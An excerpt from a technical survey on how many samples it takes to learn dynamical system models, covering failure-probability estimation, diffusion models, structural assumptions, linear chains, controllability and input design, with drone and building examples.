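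Suppose the true failure probability is 0.001 per step and the model's total variation error is at most 0.01. The model's failure probability can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.011. A model that omits failures but is otherwise correct has an error of only 0.001, which is well within the limit. If failures at different steps are independent, a drone that takes 50 steps a second has a 63% chance of failing within 20 seconds, but the chance under this model is zero.

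Wasserstein distance can hide a larger mistake. Imagine a model that puts half of the next states 5 mm above a safety limit near the floor, when in truth they are 5 mm below it. The Wasserstein error is only 5 mm (half of the probability moves 1 cm), but the failure probability is wrong by 0.5. A safety margin gives some protection. If probability moves by W on average, at most a fraction W/r of it can move by r or more, so

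true failure probability ≤ model's probability of coming within r of the unsafe region + W/r

If the Wasserstein error W is 1 cm and the margin r is 10 cm, W/r is 0.1, which is a hundred times the failure probability in the example. W would have to fall to 0.1 mm for W/r to equal that probability, 0.001.

Estimating a small failure probability by learning the whole distribution takes far more samples than counting failures directly. To estimate a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10%, we need a total variation error of about 0.0001. For the planar drone with β = β′ = 1, the formula gives 10⁶⁴ samples. Counting takes about 100,000 steps, enough to see about 100 failures, regardless of the state dimension. But the count only gives the average failure rate of the controller that produced the data, and on a real drone it requires about 100 crashes.

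### What diffusion models can and can't avoid

Generative models can learn complicated distributions and produce random samples from the learned distribution. One common type, the diffusion model, learns to remove noise gradually added to its training data. It generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. A conditional diffusion model also receives an input, which for a transition model would be the current state and action.

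Conditional diffusion models learn about as efficiently as any method can. Tang and Yang's lower bound in Wasserstein distance matches, up to logarithmic factors, an upper bound that earlier work proved for these models. For total variation, they cite a 2024 result by Fu and colleagues whose exponent also matches the minimax rate when β = β′. Using a diffusion model therefore does not reduce the sample counts in the table. If we assume only that the density is Lipschitz, it still needs about 10¹⁶ samples for the planar drone in total variation.

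The rates improve when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. For instance, if gusts change only the drone's velocities during a step, the next position and pitch follow exactly from the current state. The possible next states then lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the six-dimensional state space, and the surface moves as the current state changes. Tang and Yang show that the dimension of this surface replaces n_x in the rate, and the dimension of the set of inputs replaces d. The rate also includes an additional term for locating the surface. If the planar drone's inputs filled only a four-dimensional set, the number of samples needed for a Wasserstein error of 0.1 with β = 1 would fall from 10¹⁰ to about 10⁶. Total variation is useless here because the learned surface almost never coincides with the true one, and the distance is then 1.

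*Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for learning a single distribution, without inputs. It assumes that the data lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace and bounds the error in the score, the quantity a diffusion model estimates in order to remove noise. The upper and lower bounds depend on k but not on the total number of variables. They also include a term for the shift between the training distribution and the target, which more data does not reduce. A model trained on a drone's flights in calm air would have this error when the drone flies in wind.

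*Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) covers distributions with several peaks, like the landing that either sticks or bounces. Tang and Yang note that earlier proofs of intrinsic-dimension rates typically assume the density stays above a fixed positive minimum wherever outcomes are possible, which fits rare failures poorly. Their proof requires only some positive probability near every possible outcome, though its constants depend on how small that probability is.

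For states that take only finitely many values, *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) proves a total variation error rate of √(s/N), where N is the number of samples and s is the effective support size, roughly the number of values that hold nearly all the probability. Six variables with ten values each have a million combinations. If nearly all next states fall in 100 of them, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁴ samples, compared with 10⁸ if they spread over all million. A plain table of observed frequencies achieves the same rate, so the smaller sample requirement comes from the concentrated distribution, not the diffusion model. An error of 0.1 is still a hundred times larger than a failure probability of 0.001.

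## Which kinds of structure avoid exponential growth?

In a building with twelve rooms in a row and the heating off, the state is the list of room temperatures, so n_x and d are both 12. A learner who assumes only that the dynamics are Lipschitz needs about 10¹⁴ samples for an error of 0.1. An engineer also knows that heat flows mainly between adjacent rooms, that it flows at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference, and that on most days all twelve temperatures rise and fall together. Each of these facts makes the class of possible systems much smaller.

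The table gives sample counts for twelve state variables under several assumptions, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and all other constants set to 1. The counts come from theorems that use different error measures, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Assumption | Order of N | N for twelve variables |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only | ε^−(2+d) | 10¹⁴ |
| Linear, with noise in every direction | n_x log(n_x/δ) / ε² | 9 × 10³ |
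| Known nonlinearity, unknown weights | n_x² / ε² | 10⁴ |
| Simple regimes with known boundaries | 12 n_x² / (ε²δ) per regime and action | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Each variable depends on k = 3 variables | ε^−(2+k) | 10⁵ |
| Inputs near a three-dimensional surface | ε^−(2+3) | 10⁵ |
| Smoothness order β = d | ε^−3 times a large constant | over 10⁶ for a polynomial fit |

### Linear dynamics with noise in every direction

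If heat flow is proportional to temperature difference, then x' = Ax + w, where A is a 12 × 12 matrix of unknown weights and w is noise from sunlight, people and open doors. Least squares picks the A with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, state how much data this takes when the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in A is at most ε if

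N ≥ c · (σ²/λ) · [n_x log(n_x/δ) + log det(Γ_N Γ_k⁻¹)] / ε²

The error in A is the largest factor by which the difference between the true and estimated matrices can stretch a vector. The other factors work as follows:

- 1/ε² is the usual cost of averaging out noise.
- n_x appears because A has n_x² unknown entries and each sample supplies n_x numbers, so matching the unknowns takes at least n_x samples. The logarithm covers the cost of being right in every direction at once.
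- Γ_k is the covariance of the state k steps after it starts from zero, for some fixed k much smaller than N. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is the variance in the direction where the state moves least. Noise in every direction keeps λ at or above σ², so σ²/λ is at most 1.
- The log-determinant compares the spread of the states after N steps with their spread after k steps. It levels off if the system is stable. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that it grows at most logarithmically with N, and polynomially with n_x, for any system with bounded weights whose states don't grow exponentially.
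- c is a numerical constant that doesn't depend on the system.

Going from six rooms to twelve raises the main term from about 3,800 samples to 8,500. Tsiamis and colleagues report a lower bound that also grows in proportion to n_x/ε², so no method can do much better.

Linearity also helps with uniform error. If the error in A is at most ε, the prediction at any state x is off by at most ε times the length of x, even if the building has never been in that state. A Lipschitz model has no such guarantee away from its data. Without the noise condition, however, some classes of linear systems need exponentially many samples.

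### A known nonlinearity with unknown weights

Linear models fail when the response to an input saturates. For example, genes in a cell regulate one another, but a gene's activity levels off as the signals it receives get stronger. A common model is x' = φ(Ax) + w, where φ is a known S-shaped function applied to each entry of Ax, and A contains the unknown influence strengths.

Ziemann and colleagues show that the least-squares prediction error for such a system shrinks as √(n_x²/N), up to logarithmic factors. The linear bound has n_x in place of n_x² because it measures the error in A rather than in the predicted state. A state whose n_x entries are each around 1 in size has length about √n_x, so a squared error of n_x/N in the matrix becomes n_x²/N in the prediction. Their proof also requires each step to multiply the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is below 1. Part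 of the sample count grows as 1/(1 − L)², which is 100 at L = 0.9.

*Learning nonlinear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (Foster, Rakhlin and Sarkar, 2020) gives an algorithm that recovers A itself with an optimal number of samples. The algorithm also works for functions with flat sections, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives guarantees for plain gradient descent on stable systems.

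The same approach extends to any model with p unknown parameters. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the regret, an agent's total extra loss compared with the best policy, at order √(mNp) over N steps, where m is the number of action variables. The average extra loss per step is then √(mp/N). With constants set to 1, a drone model with three unknown constants and two thrusts gets this average down to 0.1 in about 600 steps. The theorem also covers neural networks, but one with a million parameters would need 2 × 10⁸ steps, or 46 days at 50 steps a second, so having a finite number of parameters helps only if that number is small.

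### Switching between simple regimes

A wheeled robot moves differently on grass and on tarmac, but similarly on different patches of grass. In *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009) model the change in state as a fixed offset plus Gaussian noise. The offset and the noise covariance depend only on the terrain type and the action, so the robot can pool data from every patch of the same type.

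They prove that 12n_x²B²/(ε²δ) samples per type and action are enough to estimate every offset and covariance to within ε, where B bounds the entries of the covariance matrix. The factor 1/δ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise. For the offset alone, with twelve variables, their bound gives about 4 million samples, while a standard bound for Gaussian noise gives about 5,000.

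Finding a near-optimal policy takes far more samples in Brunskill and colleagues' analysis. The bound grows as n_x⁸/(1 − α)⁸, where α is the discount factor. With n_x = 12 and α = 0.9, these two factors alone come to 4 × 10¹⁶, more than the 10¹⁴ samples for learning a Lipschitz function of twelve variables. A polynomial bound therefore doesn't guarantee a practical number of samples at the dimensions of a real robot. In experiments, their algorithm quickly learned good strategies for choosing a route to work, in a simulator built on recorded car journeys, and for driving a small robot car over varied terrain. The bound is probably much higher than the number of samples the problem requires.

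The robot also has to know in advance which terrain type each state belongs to. If the boundary between terrain types could be any Lipschitz surface, it could have a small bulge in any of the roughly (1/h)^(d−1) cells of width h along it. Finding the boundary would then take exponentially many samples, even if the dynamics on each side were simple.

### Variables that depend on only a few others

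Suppose warm air also moves through the doorways, so heat flow is nonlinear and nobody knows the formula. Each room's next temperature still depends only on its own temperature and those of its two neighbours. Learning a Lipschitz function of three inputs takes about 10⁵ samples, a billion times fewer than for twelve inputs. All twelve rooms can share the same data, which have to cover every combination of three adjacent temperatures but not every combination of all twelve.

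The learner doesn't need to know which rooms are adjacent. There are 220 ways to choose three rooms out of twelve, so it can fit 2,640 candidate functions (220 for each room) and keep the one that predicts new data best for each room. Choosing among M candidates takes about log M · σ²/ε² extra samples, which is about 800 here. Some methods identify the relevant variables while fitting the function, and *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* (2020) notes that their sample complexity depends only on the number of relevant variables.

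Sparse linear systems need even fewer samples. The method in *Learning Sparse Dynamical Systems from a Single Sample Trajectory* (2019) needs fewer than ordinary least squares when the dependencies are few compared with the number of state and action variables. *Support Recovery for the Drift Coefficient of High-Dimensional Diffusions* (2013) studies how long one must watch such a system to find out which variables influence which. The time grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, so going from 12 rooms to 144 would roughly double it. Reading the thermometers more often hardly shortens it, because the variables take time to affect one another.

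Buildings fit this assumption, but many robots don't, because the parts of a jointed body push on one another and a torque at one joint moves the rest. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues tested the assumption in *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) on eight simulated control tasks with 4 to 18 state variables. They computed the exact derivatives of the simulator's step function along trajectories from trained controllers and counted the pairs of variables where one never affected the other. Four tasks had no such pairs. In the other four, between 5% and 19% of the derivatives with respect to the state were always zero. Every action affected every state variable in all eight tasks.

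The test is strict because any derivative above 10⁻¹² counts as a dependency, and many of these dependencies may be too weak to matter to a planner. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) covers this case for systems with finitely many states. It splits the dynamics into components that each involve a few variables, and the number of samples required is almost proportional to the number needed for the largest component alone. The dependencies that the split ignores add a bias.

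Pandaram and colleagues also found that the dependencies change with the state. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, many variables are independent while the object turns freely, and fewer when the finger touches it. *MoCoDA* (2022) analyses models that allow a different set of dependencies in each region of the state space. The number of regions can grow exponentially, because groups of variables can interact in many ways, but the base is about 2. Twelve variables would give about 4,000 regions, compared with 10¹² entries in a full table with ten values per variable.

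### States near a low-dimensional surface

Even if every room affects every other, the building's temperatures may stay within a small part of the state space. The outside temperature, the hour and the time since the heating went off might determine all twelve temperatures to within a small error. The states then lie near a three-dimensional surface, so their intrinsic dimension is 3.

A nearest-neighbour method exploits this without finding the surface. To predict the next state, it averages what followed the 100 most similar states in the data. If 10⁵ samples spread evenly over a three-dimensional surface about one unit across, roughly 100 of them lie within 0.1 of any point on it. That is enough for an error of about 0.1, as with local averaging over three inputs. The same number of samples would be enough for a building with 1,200 rooms if its states lay on such a surface.

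Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that nearest-neighbour regression achieves the rate with the intrinsic dimension in place of d. Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved a corresponding result for deep neural networks in 2020. Tang and Yang's rates for learning the whole next-state distribution improve in the same way.

The states only need to lie close to the surface. Scatter much smaller than the averaging distance of 0.1 makes little difference. Strong noise in every direction would push the states off the surface and raise the dimension again, although such noise helps a linear learner.

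The model is accurate only near the surface, which seriously limits planning. If the planar drone always flies under the same controller, which sets both thrusts from the state, the model's inputs lie on a surface of at most six dimensions instead of eight. This cuts the Lipschitz count from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸. But the data then contain only one action for each state, so they don't show what a different thrust would have done, which a planner needs to know to compare actions.

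### Very smooth dynamics

If the smoothness order β grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, then d no longer appears in the exponent of ε. With β = d, Stone's rate gives a sample count that scales as ε^−3 for any d, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. A drone's dynamics are smooth enough for this in free flight, but not on contact with the floor.

However, the constant still depends on the dimension. For β = 12, the local fit uses polynomials of degree 11, which have 1,352,078 coefficients in twelve variables. For β = 16 in sixteen variables, the number is about 300 million. This method therefore avoids exponential growth in the extra samples needed for greater accuracy, but it still needs a number of samples exponential in d to start with.

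A simpler problem requires less smoothness. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* requires only an estimate of how much a variable still varies, on average, once certain other variables are known. If β is at least d/2, this estimate takes polynomially many samples. Learning f itself at β = d/2 takes about ε^−4 samples, again times a constant that depends on d.

### Physical equations as extra information

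Physics often provides an equation that the unknown function must satisfy. For instance, the force on an atom is the negative slope of its energy, so force measurements help to determine the energy function. In *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) analyse learning a function from n noisy values and m noisy measurements of a known combination of its derivatives. In their examples, with plenty of derivative data, the error shrinks at rates from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), depending on how tightly the derivative data constrain the function. For an error of 0.1, these rates correspond to 10,000 and 100 values respectively.

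The faster rate can require many derivative measurements. In the most favourable case of the theorem, m must be about n², so 100 values require about 10,000 derivative measurements, and the total is no smaller than before. The faster rate still helps if derivatives are easy to measure, or if the equation is known exactly, because the learner can then evaluate it at any number of points.

Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, prove a similar result for data from a single trajectory. They add a penalty for violating a known differential equation. If the true dynamics nearly satisfy the equation, the squared error shrinks as 1/N instead of N^(−2β/(2β+d)). In a simulation of a unicycle robot, a penalty on sideways motion changed the measured rate from N^(−0.68) to N^(−1.09). The unicycle's constraint links two outputs, whereas the equation in the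 theorem applies to each output separately, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem.

Neither paper shows that using a physical equation avoids exponential growth when the system is merely Lipschitz. Scampicchio and colleagues assume that β is at least 2d, and at β = 2d the sample count without the equation already scales as ε^−2.5. For an error of 0.1, the equation lowers the count from about 300 to 100, ignoring constants. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' slowest rate, n^(−1/4), is Stone's rate for β = d/2. In both cases, strong smoothness already removes d from the exponent, and the equation improves the rate further.

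### When the structure is only approximately right

Real systems rarely satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. For example, a linear model of a drone near hover uses θ in place of sin θ. At a pitch of 0.5 radians the two differ by 0.02, so the predicted horizontal acceleration is wrong by 0.2 m/s². More data makes the estimated weights more precise but doesn't remove this error. Scampicchio and colleagues' bound accounts for a misfit with a term that shrinks more slowly as the sample size grows and is larger the more the true dynamics violate the equation.

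A misfit that is small only in the wrong distance can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that a linear function of M features of the state and action gives every transition probability to within an error η. If η is zero, earlier algorithms find a good policy with polynomially many samples. Du and colleagues prove that if η is above a threshold of order √(H/M), where H is the horizon, an agent may need exponentially many trajectories.

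One hard example is a binary tree with H levels. The agent goes left or right at each step, and a single state on the last level has a reward of 1. Because the agent doesn't know which state that is, it has to try the final states one by one, which takes on the order of 2^H trajectories. Each state also has a random list of features. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so on the order of H/η² features are enough to approximate every transition probability to within η, but these features contain no information about where the reward is. For H = 50 and η = 0.1, the lower bound is still on the order of 10¹⁵ trajectories, with about 55,000 features.

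The bound holds even if the agent knows the transitions exactly, because the reward is still unknown. It therefore applies to the search for a good policy, not to the number of samples needed to learn f. For model learning, it shows why the choice of error measure matters. If there are a million possible next states, errors of 0.1 in each probability can add up to 100,000, while the true probabilities add up to 1. Du and colleagues point out that polynomial bounds return if the approximation is close in total variation, which limits the sum of the errors.

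### Can data confirm the structure?

Data can check cheaply whether a structured model is accurate on average. Suppose the noise is known to be Gaussian with variance 1, and we test the model on new samples. If the model is perfect, its mean squared prediction error is 1. If it has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the figure is 1.01. With 20,000 test samples, the random fluctuation in this average is about 0.01, so detecting the difference reliably takes several times that many. The dimension doesn't enter the calculation. (If the noise variance is unknown, the test can't tell a poor model from a noisy system.)

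Confirming uniform accuracy is much harder. The true system could follow the assumed structure everywhere except for a Lipschitz bump in one cell. Ruling out every such bump takes about as many samples as learning f without assuming any structure, which is 10¹⁴ for the twelve rooms. Structure therefore saves samples only if there is a reason other than the data to believe in it, such as a conservation law or the layout of the building.

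In the finger task, a learner that had only seen the object spin freely could conclude that many pairs of variables are independent, and tests on similar data would misleadingly confirm this. It would stop being true once the finger touched the object, and contact is often when a robot does damage.

A false assumption can invalidate a safety guarantee without widening the error bars. Tsiamis and colleagues caution that the methods they survey depend on a noise assumption that in effect requires the model class to contain the true system. If it doesn't, the confidence region still shrinks as data accumulate, but it can shrink around the wrong values. For example, an engineer might accurately estimate a drone's mass and moment of inertia from hovering and climbing flights. The model's predictions for a fast descent would look just as certain, but they would leave out the lift lost in the drone's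 own wake.

A guarantee can still hold if it includes a separate allowance for misfit. If the engineer can argue that the wake never removes more than 10% of the lift that balances the drone's weight, the unmodelled acceleration is at most about 1 m/s², and after half a second the drone is at most 12 cm lower than predicted. The planner can keep that much extra height above the floor. More flights would reduce the uncertainty about the mass, but the 12 cm allowance would still be needed until someone collected data in fast descents or found a tighter physical limit.

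## What changes when the data must come from running the system?

Many of the sample counts so far don't apply directly to an agent that learns from one long trajectory. Successive states on a trajectory are similar, so a thousand of them can provide much less information than a thousand independent ones. The trajectory may also never pass through some states that the model has to predict. If the influence of past states fades quickly, correlation increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor. Missing states can increase it by a factor that grows exponentially with n_x, even when the dynamics are linear.

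### Correlated samples

In the system x' = a·x + w, where w is noise and a = 0.9, each state is strongly correlated with the one before. A run of 1,000 states therefore gives an estimate of the long-run average state only about as accurate as 53 independent draws would. But the correlation makes a easier to learn. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1 − a², so this system needs about a quarter as many as one with a = 0.5. Its state varies more widely around zero while the noise stays the same size, which makes the effect of a easier to distinguish from the noise.

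Nonlinear systems have no such general guarantee. Ziemann and colleagues bound the error of least squares on a single trajectory by splitting the error into two parts. One part comes from the noise in the observed transitions, and because each step has fresh noise, the bound on this part is the same as for independent samples. The other part depends on how well one trajectory represents all the states the system tends to visit, and a trajectory that stays in one region for hours represents them badly.

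The theorem therefore needs a condition on how fast the influence of past states fades. One option is contraction, where each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, with L below 1. Another is mixing, where the distribution of the state approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting point. The mixing time is the number of steps until the total variation distance between these two distributions is at most 1/4. If the mixing time is 50 steps, a million samples count for about as much as 20,000 independent ones in the part of the bound that depends on representation.

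Under either condition, least squares reaches the best rate for independent samples, N^(−1/(2+q)), provided that the metric-entropy exponent q is below 2. For a Lipschitz system with one state variable and no action, the bound is

error ≲ [(1 − L)^(−2/3) + σ^(2/3)] · N^(−1/3)

With σ = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 17,000 samples for L = 0.5 and about 180,000 for L = 0.9.

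The condition on q limits how many state variables the optimal-rate theorem covers. Without actions, q is n_x/β, so the theorem covers only n_x = 1 for Lipschitz dynamics, up to three state variables for β = 2, and up to seven for β = 4, which is enough for the planar drone under a fixed controller. For q above 2 the general bound still applies, but the best rate it gives is N^(−1/(2q)). At that rate, six state variables with Lipschitz dynamics would need about 10¹² samples for an error of 0.1, while local averaging on independent samples needs 10⁸. The slow rate comes from the noise part of the bound, which would be just as large for independent samples, so correlation doesn't explain the gap. The rate may be slow only because least squares is hard to analyse over such a rich class.

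It is still unclear how many systems need to mix. Linear systems don't need to, and Ziemann and colleagues cite a 2021 result that removes the mixing requirement for x' = φ(Ax) + w when φ satisfies a strong invertibility condition. They leave other nonlinear systems as an open problem.

All of these guarantees concern the error averaged over the states that the system visits. A drone that hovers for a week produces plenty of well-mixed data, but the guarantees don't ensure that a model learned from it will be accurate for other maneuvers.

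### A disturbance that fades along a chain

Suppose water runs through a row of tanks, from tank n_x down to tank 1, and the state lists how far each tank's temperature is from normal. At each step, a tank keeps a quarter of its own deviation and picks up a quarter of the upstream tank's deviation. Random disturbances directly affect only the two end tanks. Tsiamis and Pappas use a linear system with these weights to show that some classes of linear systems need exponentially many samples.

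The weight that connects tank 2 to tank 1 is hard to learn. The learner can detect its effect only when tank 2's temperature changes, and the only disturbance that reaches tank 2 starts at the far end of the row and weakens at every link. Tsiamis and Pappas show that the variance of tank 2's temperature is at most 4^(2−n_x)/3. With twelve tanks, its standard deviation is below 0.0006, while the noise that acts directly on tank 1 has a standard deviation of 1.

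The lower bound compares two systems that differ only in this weight, by 2ε. From the same state, their predictions for tank 1 differ by 2ε times tank 2's temperature. Each sample therefore gives, on average, 2ε² times the variance of tank 2 in units of information for telling the systems apart. A method that is right about both systems with probability 1 − δ needs roughly log(1/δ) units in total. Dividing one by the other gives, for every possible method,

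N ≥ (4^(n_x−3) / (3ε²)) · log(1/δ)

The proof requires ε to be at most 1/(16(n_x + 1)), which is about 0.005 for twelve tanks. The table uses ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.01 to compare this bound with the polynomial count for linear systems that have noise in every direction. The constant in the polynomial count is set to 1.

| State variables | Noise in every direction | Chain, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
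| 6 | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 2 × 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| 24 | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

At 50 samples a second, the chain of six takes at least six days and the chain of twelve at least 64 years.

The chain is hard to learn because the product of many link weights becomes tiny, even though each weight is 1/4. If a single link could be arbitrarily weak, the sample complexity would be infinite, as Tsiamis and Pappas prove with only three state variables. They rule out such cases by requiring a minimum distance from uncontrollability, which is the smallest change to the weights that would cut some part of the state off from the disturbances. The required distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/n_x.

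A heater at the far end could replace the random disturbance there. If it applies random inputs of limited energy, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of tanks. Polynomially many samples can be enough if the heater's energy grows exponentially, with the amplitude at least doubling for every extra tank. Few real heaters could do that, and on a robot large inputs are often dangerous.

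### The controllability index

The distance a disturbance has to travel is the important factor in this example. The controllability index κ measures it as the number of steps before the inputs and disturbances can influence every direction of the state. κ is 1 if noise acts directly on every variable, and n_x − 1 for the row of tanks with disturbances at both ends.

Tsiamis and Pappas prove that, for systems at a sufficient distance from uncontrollability, least squares with random inputs needs at most

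N of order poly(n_x)^κ · poly(1/ε, log(1/δ))

where poly stands for some polynomial. If κ stays fixed as the system grows, N is polynomial in n_x. A large κ allows exponential growth but doesn't make it certain.

Drones are among the easy cases. In a planar drone near hover, a difference between the two thrusts changes the pitch rate first, then the pitch, then the horizontal velocity, and then the horizontal position, so κ is 4. The full drone has twice as many state variables, but κ is still 4 because it has four rotors. Long chains are more likely in systems that extend through space and have few actuators, such as pipelines.

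The paper's simulations are consistent with this, though they test only least squares. Each sample count comes from the average error over 1,000 simulated runs. In one set of systems, each state variable keeps half of its own value and adds the full value of the next variable in the chain.

- With an input on the last variable only, the number of samples appears to grow exponentially with n_x.
- With a second input in the middle, κ falls to about n_x/2 and the growth still looks exponential.
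- With an input on every second variable, κ is 2 and the growth becomes polynomial.

The links in these systems have a weight of 1, so no single link is weak. Whether every other method would also need exponentially many samples here is an open question. When each variable keeps all of its own value instead of half, the sample count rises by only about five per added variable, up to nine variables, the most for which the computation was reliable. Disturbances then accumulate, which probably makes them easier to detect.

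### Is control easier than learning the model?

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that learning to control a system can be hard even though an agent might not need to know all of the system's weights to control it well. They study stabilization, which means finding a feedback rule that stops the state from drifting away.

In their example, the first state variable adds up its own noise and drifts further and further. The controller can push it back only through a chain of links with weight μ, and the last link has weight +μ in one system and −μ in the other. A rule that stabilizes one system fails on the other, so the agent must find out the sign. Any method that fails with probability at most δ must satisfy

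N·σ_u² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · log(1/(3δ))

where σ_u² limits the average energy of the inputs. For μ = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,800 samples for κ = 6 and 7.4 million for κ = 12. The agent may choose its inputs in any way it likes within the energy limit, so clever experiments can't remove the exponential growth.

The construction relies on noise that acts on only one variable, and it is unknown whether stabilization can be this hard when noise acts on all of them. For a different measure of difficulty, Tsiamis and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound that allows noise in every direction. The task is to minimise a quadratic cost while learning, and the measure is the regret. Over a long run, the worst-case regret is at least

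2^((κ−1)/2) / (4√n_x) · √N

The factor in front of √N is 2.3 for 12 state variables and κ = 11, and about 40,000 for 42 variables and κ = 41.

In a chain of integrators, each variable adds up the values of the one behind it, so a small input at one end grows into a large deviation at the other instead of fading. The agent has to disturb the system a little to learn the system's weights, and these disturbances grow large enough to hurt its performance.

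If every link in a system has at least a fixed minimum strength, the number of samples needed to stabilize it and the regret both have proven upper bounds that are exponential in κ but otherwise polynomial in n_x. Both are therefore polynomial in n_x if κ grows no faster than log n_x.

### Designing the inputs

Within a fixed energy budget, some inputs are more informative than others. Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, work out the best random inputs for a stable linear system x' = Ax + Bu + w, where B is known and noise acts in every direction. The learner may choose how strongly to shake the system in each direction, but the inputs must average zero. Let λ* be the largest variance that such inputs can guarantee in the direction where the state moves least. For small ε, the number of samples any such method needs is, up to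 factors that don't depend on n_x, ε or δ, at least

(n_x + log(1/δ)) / (λ* ε²)

The best inputs depend on A, which the learner doesn't know yet. The algorithm first applies random inputs of equal strength in all directions and makes a rough estimate of A. It then treats this estimate as correct, computes the best inputs by convex optimisation, and uses them for the rest of the run. The first phase needs about N^(2/3) of the N samples. For small ε and δ, the total number of samples matches the lower bound up to constant factors, assuming the learner can reset the state to zero between the phases.

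In a test on a simulated system with four variables, the algorithm ran without the reset. After a first phase of 850 steps, its error quickly approached that of a method given A from the start, and the two errors were almost the same after 25,000 steps. Every variable had its own input, so κ was 1. In a long chain with few actuators, λ* can be very small, and the sample count then stays high even with the best inputs.

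Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) found in *High Effort, Low Gain* that designed inputs don't always beat random ones. In their setting, the learner must identify the true model from a finite list of linear models. One example has two state variables, one input and two candidate models, which differ only in whether one weight is 0.1 or 0.2. Every input sequence with the same energy is equally informative about that weight, so designing the input doesn't help.

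They then add d more state variables that have their own inputs and no connection to the unknown weight. Random inputs with energy divided equally among them now put only 1/(d + 1) of that energy into the input that helps identify the weight. A designed sequence puts all its energy there, so its lower bound is the same as before the extra variables were added. With eleven extra variables and little process noise, the lower bound for random inputs is about twelve times higher. The designed sequence's advantage is useful, but it grows only linearly with the dimension and requires the learner to know in advance which part of the system is uncertain.

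### When random inputs are enough

For nonlinear systems, random inputs can fail completely because they may never push the state into a region where some part of the dynamics becomes active. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, identify a large class where this can't happen. The dynamics have the form

x' = Θ·φ(x, u) + w

where φ is a known list of features, such as sin θ or a product of two velocities, and Θ is a matrix of unknown weights. They make the following assumptions:

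- Every feature is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify. No feature is a linear combination of the others.
- The noise and the random inputs are independent over time, bounded, and have an average of zero and some variance in every direction.
- Their distributions don't put all of their probability on a set of zero volume, such as a few isolated values.
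- The system is stable enough that bounded noise and inputs keep the state bounded. A known analytic controller may provide this stability, with random noise added to its actions.

Under these assumptions, the least-squares error in Θ shrinks as 1/√N. The proof uses the fact that an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of zero volume. The data could miss some combination of weights only if the state stayed where the matching combination of features is zero, and the noise keeps pushing the state off any such set. Every combination of features therefore shows up in the data at some minimum rate.

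Musavi and colleagues leave open how this minimum rate depends on n_x, so their result guarantees the usual 1/ε² scaling but not that the number of samples grows polynomially with n_x. The row of tanks would satisfy their assumptions if we added bounded noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each middle tank and bounded the noise at the ends, because linear functions are analytic. Yet with a long enough row, tank 2 would still move by only about 0.001, and learning its effect on tank 1 would take about a million times as many samples as if it moved by 1.

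In a simulated drone with 13 state variables and seven unknown physical parameters, the measured error did fall as 1/√N. The paper also analyses set-membership estimation, which keeps every Θ consistent with a known limit on the noise. If the noise often comes close to that limit, the size of the set shrinks roughly as 1/N, so halving it takes only about twice as much data.

The theorem can fail when the dynamics are smooth but not analytic. Musavi and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = e^(−1/x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise, which is smooth everywhere but not analytic at zero. Their system is x' = a·f(x − 4) + b·u + w, with inputs u between −2 and 2 and noise w between −1 and 1. While x is below 4, the term with a is zero, so for b = 1 the next state is at most 3. A state that starts below 4 therefore never reaches 4, and the data contain no information about a. Choosing the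 inputs differently would not help unless they were allowed to exceed 2.

In a version with Gaussian noise, the number of steps needed to observe the hidden term grows exponentially with n_x. The term becomes active only when the state's distance from the origin exceeds n_x, and until then the next state is the sum of two standard Gaussian vectors, the input and the noise. With six variables, the state exceeds this distance about once in 160 steps. With twelve, it does so about once in 7 billion steps, or nearly five years at 50 steps a second. An agent that could choose its inputs could exceed the distance with a few large ones, whose size needs to grow only in proportion to n_x, but it would have to suspect that the dynamics differ farther out.

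Contact is a common example in robotics. The floor has no effect on a drone until the drone touches it, so an agent that applies random thrusts at a height of 2 m learns nothing about how the drone bounces.

### Exploring on purpose

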